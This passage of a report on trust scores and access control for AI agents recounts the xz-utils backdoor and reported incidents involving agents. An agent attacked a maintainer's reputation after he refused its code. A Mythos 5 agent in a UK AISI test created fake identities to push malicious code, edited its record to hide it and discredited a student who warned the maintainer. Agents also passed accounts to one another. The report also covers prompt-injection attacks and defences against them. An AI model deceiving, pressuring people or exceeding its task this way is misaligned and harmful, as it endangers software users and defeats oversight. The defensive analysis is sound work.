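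If buyers recognise half of all false claims and challenge half of those, *p* is 1/4 and cheating pays as well as honesty. If they successfully challenge only one false claim in ten, the stake on an $8 product would have to exceed $20 for honesty to pay better. An attacker with no honest business still profits from cheating against an $8 stake until *p* reaches 3/4.

In TruthMarketTwin, every buyer learned the true quality immediately after the purchase, and the market judged each challenge without error. But the owners of the catalogue discover a false price only when they check it, and a supplier may dispute their finding. If the judge of these disputes can make mistakes, a rival could use false challenges to take an honest supplier's stake, which would make bad-mouthing more profitable than it is with ratings.

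The published totals suggest that successful challenges played little or no part in the results. In the warrant market without notices, sellers sold an average of 364.6 honest high-quality units, 83.0 honest low-quality ones and 14.0 falsely advertised ones. Without challenges, the buyers' combined gain would be

364.6 × 4 + 83.0 × 1 − 14.0 × 4 = $1,485.4

This is exactly the reported total, although each successful challenge should have added $7 to it. The sellers' profit on false listings also comes to the full $6 per unit. Either sellers left the warrant off their false listings, or buyers didn't challenge them, or the totals omit the stakes.

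Sellers could easily have left the warrant off, because buyers bought everything, with or without one. In Lei and colleagues' theoretical analysis, warrants separate honest sellers from cheats if buyers refuse unwarranted claims of high quality and challenge every false warrant. The GPT-4o buyers did not refuse unwarranted claims, and the totals give no sign that they challenged every false warrant. The fall in cheating may therefore show that GPT-4o sellers behaved differently after reading about penalties, even though they could easily have avoided the penalties by leaving off the warrant.

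### How a contributor earns the right to change code

Anyone can read an open-source program's code and propose a change. On GitHub, the main site for open-source projects, a proposed change is called a pull request. A maintainer, one of the people responsible for the project, reviews the request and decides whether to merge it into the program. Contributors who have sent many good changes sometimes receive the right to merge code or publish new versions themselves. This works like the catalogue's access threshold, except that the maintainers use judgement instead of a formula.

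Humans have already abused this system in xz-utils, a set of data-compression tools that most Linux systems include. From 2021, somebody using the name Jia Tan sent useful changes to the project. Other accounts, which many investigators suspect were part of the same operation, complained that the maintainer was too slow and urged him to accept help. Jia Tan then became a co-maintainer.

In early 2024, Jia Tan published versions containing a hidden backdoor that could have let its owner run commands on some computers through their remote-login service. Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer, discovered and disclosed it that March after noticing that logins took about half a second longer. Most widely used Linux systems hadn't yet adopted those versions. Nobody has publicly established who directed Jia Tan. The attacker obtained the right to publish releases using delayed betrayal and what looks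 like a small Sybil attack.

### An agent with 103 pull requests

Jia Tan spent more than two years building trust before releasing the backdoor. In February 2026, an AI agent calling itself Kai Gritun built a track record much faster. Socket, a software security company, counted 103 pull requests from the agent to 95 code repositories in two weeks.

The agent used its merged contributions as a credential. According to CSO Online's *Open source maintainers being targeted by AI agent* (2026), it emailed Nolan Lawson, a Socket developer who maintains the PouchDB database. It introduced itself as an autonomous AI agent and offered to contribute to other important projects, mentioning "6+ merged PRs on OpenClaw", a popular open-source program for running agents.

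Neither the agent's owner nor its instructions are publicly known. The agent sought work on more projects, and some maintainers accepted its changes. But having a pull request merged doesn't give its author the right to make the next change without review, and the published evidence doesn't show that the agent asked for or received that right. No malicious code or intent was found.

Socket calls this "reputation farming" and argues that agents able to submit huge numbers of pull requests could prepare the way for attacks on important software. The warning is reasonable, but it concerns what somebody could do with a record of accepted contributions. An honest newcomer looking for work would also send useful changes to many projects and mention the ones that were accepted. The case mainly shows that such a record now takes little effort to build.

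### An attack on a maintainer's reputation

Another agent responded to a refusal by attacking the person who had refused it. In February 2026, an agent called MJ Rathbun, which ran on OpenClaw, submitted a pull request proposing a small performance improvement to matplotlib, a charting library downloaded about 130 million times a month. Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about AI, notes that the request addressed an issue labeled "Good first issue", which projects use for tasks suited to new contributors.

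Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer of Matplotlib, closed an AI agent's pull request because the project requires a human who understands the change to be involved in any new code. Shambaugh recounts in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* that the agent then researched his past contributions and personal information and published a blog post about him. It accused him of prejudice, insecurity and fear of competition, and presented invented details as facts. The agent later apologised.

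This was an unusual form of bad-mouthing because it targeted the person who controlled access, not a rival. Shambaugh believes the agent was trying to shame him into accepting its code, but it did not succeed. The agent sought to have a single change merged, and nothing suggests that the change was malicious.

The agent's operator later came forward anonymously and claimed to have told the agent to find and fix bugs in scientific software and to blog about its work, but not to attack anyone. When the agent reported comments on its pull requests, the operator usually replied with something like "you respond, dont ask me". The operator also published the file that defined the agent's personality. The file included instructions for the agent not to stand down when it was right and not to let humans or AI intimidate it. The agent could edit this file, and the operator did not know when some of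 those lines had appeared.

After weighing this account, Shambaugh estimated a 75 per cent chance that the agent acted without direction, a 20 per cent chance that the operator directed or approved the attack, and a 5 per cent chance that a human was posing as an agent. The agent made the request, the attack and the apology within 59 hours of continuous activity, and it wrote posts of about 1,000 words faster than a person could have researched them. But nobody can verify the operator's story, and there are no records of what the operator told the agent. Even on the most likely account, a person gave the agent a combative personality, or let it develop one, and then stopped supervising it.

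Shambaugh thinks the attack was ineffective against him but could work on someone else. He also asks what would happen if an employer's AI system found the post while assessing his job application. That system would be in the same position as the catalogue's service agent receiving a complaint from an unknown witness.

### An agent that invented its own supporters

The clearest case of an agent manipulating trust comes from a safety test in which AISI, the UK government's AI Security Institute, measured how well seven models could attack a simulated computer network. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes 122 runs between 25 and 28 July. In ten of them, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions on the real internet. Anthropic's Mythos 5, which AISI used in 43 of the 122 runs, took 17 of these actions, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run.

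In the most serious run, a Mythos 5 agent tried to insert malicious code into a real open-source project. It researched the project's maintainers, created several fake identities and used them to pressure a maintainer to approve the code. When someone publicly challenged the request, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless and considered continuing under a new identity. The attempt failed because the maintainer refused to approve the code.

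The agent's methods match several attacks that researchers had described for reputation systems. In *UK Cyber Test*, Socket's summary of AISI's technical report, Gooding explains that the pull request contained a plausible bug fix alongside the malicious code. A second account then posed as an independent user who had reviewed the request and found it safe, which is ballot stuffing with a Sybil identity. The agent did not first build a long record as Jia Tan had, so the case isn't evidence of delayed betrayal.

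AISI staff had given the agent its task, but nobody had told it to deceive people. The staff had deliberately given it internet access and switched off the filters that normally block dangerous cyber activity, and they had not told it to stay away from real people. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions also led the agent to believe that it couldn't solve the task within the permitted limits. AISI acknowledges that these choices partly enabled the behaviour, but points out that agents also went beyond their task in some runs where they had the instructions they needed.

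AISI is also uncertain how far the model recognised that it was acting against real people, according to a passage from the technical report quoted by Willison. If the model treated the maintainer as part of the simulated exercise, its conduct is weaker evidence that it is willing to deceive real people. The maintainer faced the same false reviews either way. AISI cautions that it saw only a small number of events under unusual conditions and can't say how likely they would be elsewhere.

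A stranger to the project helped stop the attack. According to SC Media's *Student thwarted real-world supply chain attack by rogue Mythos 5 agent* (2026), a student at the University of Texas at Dallas warned the maintainer that the pull request contained malware. The agent then used its second account to try to discredit him. A Reuters report carried by Carrier Management (2026) adds that the student had come to GitHub to build a portfolio after more than 20 companies or institutions turned him down for internships. His record may have been short, but he had examined the code and had evidence for his warning, which a filter that discounted newcomers could have blocked.

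GitHub later suspended the fake accounts. AISI found no resulting real-world harm, but it warns that in several cases the outcome depended on human vigilance and came close to being harmful. Gooding reports that in a separate Anthropic test, Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, a public library of Python software, and that the package ran on 15 real systems before PyPI removed it. The agent did not have to persuade a maintainer to approve that package.

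AISI also found agents in separate runs helping one another. One agent left public messages on GitHub offering to collaborate with others working on the same challenge, along with instructions for reusing its accounts and files. Later agents found the instructions and used them. A maintainer who judged such an account by its history would have been judging the actions of several agents, and could not have told which one sent the latest request.

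## How should access depend on trust so that manipulation gains little?

A trust score should limit how much a counterparty can take before anyone checks, and a high score alone should not permit an action that could do serious harm. Then even a counterparty that manipulates its score gains little. By contrast, the catalogue's rule allows a supplier no unreviewed changes until its score reaches 0.9, then allows unlimited ones.

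### When betrayal does not pay

Let *B* be the most a party can take in one betrayal, *E* what it spent on earning trust, and *F* the profit from future dealings that it would lose. Deterrence requires at least that

*B* < *E* + *F*

Suppose a supplier spent 40 euros on the eight reviewed corrections that gave it write access, and expects another 100 dealings at a profit of 20 euros each. The right-hand side is then 40 + (100 × 20) = 2,040 euros. The supplier profits from cheating if a single false price can bring in 10,000 euros, but not if the service agent restricts unreviewed changes so that the supplier could gain at most 1,500 euros from them.

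The limit has to cover everything the supplier can do before the owners discover a betrayal. If it applied to each entry separately, a supplier that wrote twenty entries a day could take 420,000 euros between fortnightly checks. Unreliable checks also weaken deterrence. If the owners discover only one betrayal in five, the supplier's expected loss of future profit falls from 2,000 euros to 400, and taking 1,500 becomes worthwhile.

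Adding *E* and *F* makes sense for a supplier that would want its access back, because it would have to pay for trust again and would miss dealings in the meantime. A supplier that plans to leave can't recover the 40 euros by staying honest, so it compares *B* only with *F*. If it is about to close down, *F* is zero and nothing deters it. *F* is also zero for an attacker with no other business in the catalogue. The attacker compares *B* with *E* before it starts, and with a limit of 1,500 euros it would make a profit of 1,460 euros.

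Cheap forgery removes both terms. If the service agent relies on a public registry where a false rating costs less than a cent, *E* is almost zero. The supplier also keeps its future business, because it can return under a new name with new false ratings.

The service agent can raise *E* with deposits or staked warrants and protect *F* by tying records to lasting identities. Lowering *B* works even when the agent doesn't know the other party's plans or finances.

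### Roles that depend on a score

Many organisations use role-based access control, which attaches permissions to roles, such as clerk or editor, and then assigns people to those roles. This suits a company that knows its users, but a service on the open internet can't assign roles to strangers in advance. *TrustBAC* (Chakraborty and Ray, 2006) therefore gives each user a trust score from −1 to 1, which determines the roles they can take on and, through those roles, their permissions.

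The score combines the system's experience of the user, its knowledge about the user (including credentials) and recommendations from others. The system rates each event from −10 to 10, so a serious offence can count for more than a trivial one. It also gives recent periods more weight than distant ones.

In Chakraborty and Ray's example, a digital library offers a privileged role to users with scores from 0.35 to 0.6. A user with a score of 0.45 takes the role, which includes commenting on articles and uploading missing ones. The user then writes abusive comments and uploads fake files. At the next evaluation, the user's score falls to 0.345, and the library withdraws the role.

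By then the comments and files are already in the library, and the user needs only another 0.005 to get the role back. Chakraborty and Ray recognise that a user could repeat this cycle, and they recommend that trust rise slowly and fall fast. This also penalises honest users who make mistakes.

Past trust can let a user keep access after bad conduct, because the new score is a weighted average of the latest evidence and the previous score, after some decay. With equal weights and negligible decay, a user with a score of 0.6 whose latest conduct earns only 0.1 ends up at 0.35 and keeps the role. The system also keeps a separate history for each set of credentials a user presents, so someone who loses a role under one set might start again with another.

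Even so, a series of trust levels fits the deterrence condition better than a single threshold, because low scores can earn small permissions and high scores larger ones. To deter an attacker that will not stay in the catalogue, each level would have to be worth less than it costs to reach. If each good correction costs 5 euros to make, a supplier with 18 of them could make unreviewed changes worth less than 90 euros, and it would need more than 300 to reach a limit of 1,500 euros. Many honest suppliers would find that too slow to be useful.

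Later work refined how permissions depend on scores. *Trust-based Dynamic RBAC*, for example, describes a model that takes a user's trust and reputation into account when assigning permissions to roles.

### Dividing trust by risk

An AI agent can become unreliable in the middle of a task, for instance when it reads a web page with a planted instruction, while its permissions stay the same. Shi, Du and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, a survey of agent security, call this the trust-authorization mismatch. They propose allowing an action only if

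trust / risk ≥ *θ*

where *θ* is a safety margin, typically above 1. In the full version there are two margins. The agent acts on its own if the ratio reaches the higher one, asks the user if it falls between the two, and may not act if it is below the lower one.

Trust is the product of scores for the source of the agent's information, the model's certainty, the consistency of its conclusions, the tool it plans to use and the safety of what that tool will return. Risk is the highest of three scores, which rate how sensitive the data is, how hard the action is to undo and how far the damage could spread.

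In one example, an advertisement contains hidden text with an instruction for an agent to transfer money. Shi and colleagues set the agent's certainty about the text's content at 0.9, the advertisement's source score at 0.1 and the planned transfer's score at 0.3, which multiply to a trust score of 0.027. The risk is 1, so the ratio of trust to risk is far below the margin of 1.5. Under their rule, the system should block the transfer, but in the example it asks the user to confirm it.

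In their other example, the Doubao AI phone's agent reportedly tapped the screen so fast while trying to buy tickets that services such as WeChat and Alipay froze users' accounts. The user's request was genuine, but the inhuman tapping speed lowers trust enough to bring the ratio down to 0.2, below the margin of 1.2. Shi and colleagues chose the numbers in both examples themselves, and they report no experiment in which a system had to work them out during an attack.

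The ratio offers less protection against a counterparty that earns trust before betraying it. Suppose the service agent uses a supplier's score as the measure of trust, assigns direct catalogue changes a risk of 0.5 and requires a trust-to-risk ratio of at least 1.5. A newcomer with a score of 0.5 has a ratio of only 1, so it can't write to the catalogue. After 18 good corrections, a supplier has a score of 0.95 and a ratio of 1.9, so it can. A counterparty using delayed betrayal attacks when its measured trust, and therefore its ratio, is highest.

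If trust can't exceed 1, no party can reach the required trust-to-risk ratio of 1.5 for an action with a risk above 2/3. If direct changes were assigned a risk of 0.7, they would therefore all go to a person, whatever the supplier's history. The supplier can't lower the risk score through good conduct, but it might try to make a dangerous change look minor.

### Predicting an action and blocking it

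Shi and colleagues also argue that fixed permissions can't make agents safe, because no general method can determine in advance whether an agent will ever attempt something forbidden. Their proof relies on the halting problem, which shows that no single method can decide, for every program and input, whether the program will eventually stop on that input.

No checker can tell for every agent whether it is safe. An agent might have instructions to run a program and delete all the files on a computer if the program stops. A checker that could always tell whether such an agent is safe could also tell whether any program stops, which is impossible in general.

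The proof rules out prediction, but a monitor can protect the files without predicting what the agent will do. It can control the agent's access to the files and block any attempt to delete them. The agent would still count as unsafe under the proof's definition because it attempted the deletion.

Shi and colleagues extend their argument to permission checks that take context into account. They point out that a harmless command, such as listing files, may prepare for a destructive one, such as deleting them. A monitor can allow the listing and still block the deletion when the agent attempts it.

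Harm is harder to stop when every action involved is permitted. In another example from the survey, an agent with permission to read email could summarise meeting notes or extract password reset links. Similarly, a supplier with write access enters a false price with the same command as a true one, so the monitor would need independent information about the price to tell them apart.

### Checking where a request comes from

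Xu and colleagues, whose website persuaded coding agents to perform forbidden actions after five pieces of help, propose a defence that gives a source no credit for its past help. They call it action-authorization separation. Before the agent performs any action on a company's list of sensitive operations, it makes three checks:

- *Source:* the action comes from the user or a system rule, or the user has explicitly approved it.
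- *Necessity:* the agent has no safe way to complete the task without it.
- *Permission:* the company's permission table allows the party behind the request to perform this type of operation. The table forbids anything it doesn't list.

If any check fails, the agent rejects the action. It then takes a safe route if there is one, and otherwise reports that it can't complete the task.

The website that supplied a working connector and then asked the agent to load extra rules would fail all three checks. The request came from outside the company, the connector had already delivered every event, and the permission table did not allow the website to change the software.

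Xu and colleagues tested the defence on ZCode and Codex in the same 56 settings, alongside four existing approaches. Instruction hierarchy gives the owner's instructions priority over outside content. The credential check requires identifiers to match a trusted registry. CaMeL labels data by origin and restricts what untrusted data can trigger. StruQ separates instructions from retrieved facts. The table gives results as percentages of the 56 settings.

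| Defence | Attack success, Codex | Tasks completed, Codex | Attack success, ZCode | Tasks completed, ZCode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85.7 | 94.6 | 67.9 | 92.9 |
| Instruction hierarchy | 12.5 | 83.9 | 17.9 | 69.6 |
| Credential check | 17.9 | 92.9 | 12.5 | 91.1 |
| StruQ | 8.9 | 80.4 | 21.4 | 94.6 |
| CaMeL | 0.0 | 83.9 | 14.3 | 94.6 |
| Action-authorization separation | 0.0 | 100.0 | 0.0 | 100.0 |

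The comparison provides little evidence about the original versions of the four competing methods, because Xu and colleagues rewrote them all as prompts. StruQ normally involves training the model to follow only one channel of instructions, and CaMeL enforces its restrictions in the software around the model.

Action-authorization separation was also a prompt, so the attacker was trying to persuade the same model that applied the checks. Software outside the model could enforce the permission table more firmly. It could also enforce the source check if it kept a reliable record of where each request came from. Deciding whether an action is necessary would still take judgement.

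Xu and colleagues used their own attack and didn't adapt it to the defence. An attacker who knew the three checks might trick the user into approving the action, disguise the request as a system rule or make the safe route appear closed. The sample is also small. If the attack's true success rate were 5 per cent, an agent would have about a 1 in 18 chance of getting through 56 independent settings without a breach.

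Every task could be completed without the forbidden action, so an agent that always refused it could also have achieved the perfect completion rate. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether the checks allow a sensitive action when a task needs it. Taken literally, the necessity check would rule out direct write access to the catalogue, since a supplier can always submit its correction for review.

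The defence also needs complete records. If the company leaves a dangerous operation off its list, the agent performs it without any check, and a legitimate party missing from the permission table can't do its work.

### Limiting payments by trust capacity

A permission table does little to help an agent that buys from sellers it has never met. AgentValve, which Zhang and colleagues proposed in October 2026, limits how much money such sellers can take. Each agent expresses its trust in others as amounts of money, and a buyer can pay a seller only if the chains of trust between them have enough unused capacity for the whole payment.

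For example, the service agent extends 50 euros of trust to agent A, and A extends 20 to a data seller. The service agent can then pay the seller up to 20 euros. When it does, a program on a blockchain transfers the money and reserves 20 euros of capacity on both links, so no other payment can use that capacity. What happens next depends on the buyer's verdict:

- *Good:* the capacity becomes free again, and the buyer's direct trust in the seller grows by the amount of the payment.
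- *Neutral, or no verdict by the deadline:* the capacity becomes free again, and nothing else changes.
- *Bad:* the reserved capacity disappears from every link in the chain.

The proof of the protocol's bound starts from the flow limit that also restricts Sybils. Every chain from an honest buyer to a dishonest seller must cross at least one link from an honest agent to a dishonest one, so a payment of 20 euros uses at least 20 euros of capacity on these boundary links. Because the program reserves that capacity, it can't support a second payment at the same time. At any moment, therefore,

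money at risk ≤ free capacity + reserved capacity on all boundary links

The money at risk includes pending payments to dishonest sellers and any further payments they could still obtain, however many identities they use.

A new seller pays a non-refundable fee to get an equal amount of initial capacity from a TrustRoot, one of a few agents that the system assumes to be honest. An attacker that pays 100 euros can therefore initially put at most 100 euros at risk. In the deterrence condition, *B* is then no greater than *E*, so cheating straight away brings no profit.

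Delayed betrayal can still be profitable, because good service increases the buyer's trust without a fee. Suppose a buyer's direct trust in a seller is 100 euros, and the buyer makes good purchases of 100, 200 and then 400 euros. Each purchase doubles the trust, which ends at 800 euros. The seller has received 700 euros for its services and can now take 800 more in one betrayal.

Zhang and colleagues tested a prototype on a network of 1,055 agents derived from Ethereum transactions between January and August 2026. With up to 10,000 fake identities, the money at risk never exceeded the capacity of the boundary links. Under two simpler policies, which added up everyone's feedback, the money at risk grew in proportion to the number of fake identities. The experiment confirms that the prototype behaves as the proof predicts, but the simpler policies are easy to beat because they put no limit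 on the feedback they add up.

The main drawback was refused payments. Out of 100 sample requests on this network, 44 were impossible because no combination of routes had enough capacity. AgentValve admitted 41 requests with at most four chains of up to six links, and 50 with at most eight chains of up to ten links. In a simulated network of 8,192 agents with many more links, the same settings admitted 85 and 100 per cent of requests. Admitting a payment over a single link cost about $0.04 to $0.21 in Ethereum fees. Such direct payments may be common, since 87 per cent of the transfers in the Ethereum data went to recipients the sender had already paid.

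A malicious buyer can also destroy trust between honest agents by giving bad verdicts on honest sellers. Zhang and colleagues prove that if chains have at most *H* links, each euro that dishonest buyers pay to honest agents can destroy at most *H* − 1 euros of that trust. With six links, each euro can still destroy up to five. The attack may cost the buyer less than it appears, because the buyer can keep the services it paid for or get a refund.

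The limit caps the money at risk at any one moment, not the total lost over time. If a buyer doesn't notice a fraud before the deadline, the capacity becomes free and the seller can cheat again, so ten unnoticed frauds with 20 euros at risk each time would cost 200 euros. A longer deadline would give buyers more time to notice, but a malicious buyer could then repeatedly make a payment and withhold its verdict, tying up honest agents' capacity for longer each time.

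AgentValve also covers only payments. It can't limit the damage from reading a customer file or installing a supplier's code unless someone first assigns the risk a monetary value.

### What a credential proves

A service that grants permissions to named parties has to know who they are. It can use a verifiable credential, which is a digital statement about a person, company or agent, cryptographically signed by its issuer. For example, an industry association might issue one confirming that a supplier's agent belongs to a registered company. The service can then check who issued the credential, whether anyone has altered it and whether it is still current.

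As with any signed reference, this doesn't show that the statement is true. The standards body W3C says so explicitly in the *Verifiable Credentials Data Model v2.0* (2024), a draft of the standard it adopted in May 2025. According to Biometric Update's *Verifiable Credentials 2.0 now a W3C Standard*, the cryptography checks the structural validity of an issuer's claims. The service agent still has to decide whether the association is honest and examines its members carefully.

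A true credential doesn't guarantee good conduct. Chakraborty and Ray point out that it doesn't show how its holder has behaved since the issuer signed it, or whether the holder obtained it dishonestly. It also doesn't bind the holder to behave well in future. In Xu and colleagues' experiment, the credential check let through 7 of 56 attacks on ZCode and 10 on Codex. They explain that an identifier can be in the registry even though its owner has no right to perform the requested operation.

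Credentials can still strengthen deterrence by protecting *F*, the future business that a cheat would lose. A supplier that must show which company it belongs to can't easily return under a new name, and the catalogue's owners know whom to sue. Identifying suppliers this way also reduces their privacy, because different catalogues can use the credential to combine their records of one supplier. W3C gives examples that use zero-knowledge proofs, which let a holder prove a claim without revealing the data behind it.

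### Choosing a partner and granting permission

*SoK* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of security in multi-agent systems, separates admission to a system, trust among its members and the transfer of authority. Yang and colleagues note that the danger from a compromised agent depends on the authority an attacker can reach through it and on which other agents it can contact. A service can therefore use reputation to choose a partner without also using it to decide what that partner may do.

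Reputation is most useful when an agent has to choose among strangers and a bad choice does little harm. A buyer that finds 200 sellers of a short translation would have to pick at random if it ignored their records. The beta formula screens out most sellers that cheat at random. If a strategic cheat gets through, the buyer loses the price of one translation and can switch to another seller.

Granting a permission can expose the grantor to losses far larger than the value of the dealings that earned it. Jia Tan's changes to xz-utils were useful, but the right to publish new versions put many computers at risk at once. This is a reason not to grant any permission on reputation alone. A good score could make a supplier eligible for write access, but granting it would also require a contract with an identifiable owner, a deposit, a low limit or a reliable way to undo false entries.

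One objection is that an attacker can still manipulate whoever fills in the permission table, because that person will look at the same record. A contract or a limit helps because it still works after the person has misjudged the supplier. Another objection is that a service that never rewards a good record has to keep reviewing honest suppliers.

Comparing the cost of review with the possible loss can help decide where trust is enough. Suppose a review costs 3 euros and always catches a false price. If each false change could cost the catalogue 10,000 euros, review pays for itself when more than 3 in 10,000 changes are false. If each could cost 100 euros, more than 3 in 100 must be false. The service agent could let suppliers with good scores make small changes directly, up to a total limit, and send all large changes to a person for review.

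These rates shouldn't be estimated from past conduct alone, because an attacker will place its false entries wherever it expects no review. Checking a random sample of the small changes would make it harder for the attacker to predict which ones will go unreviewed.
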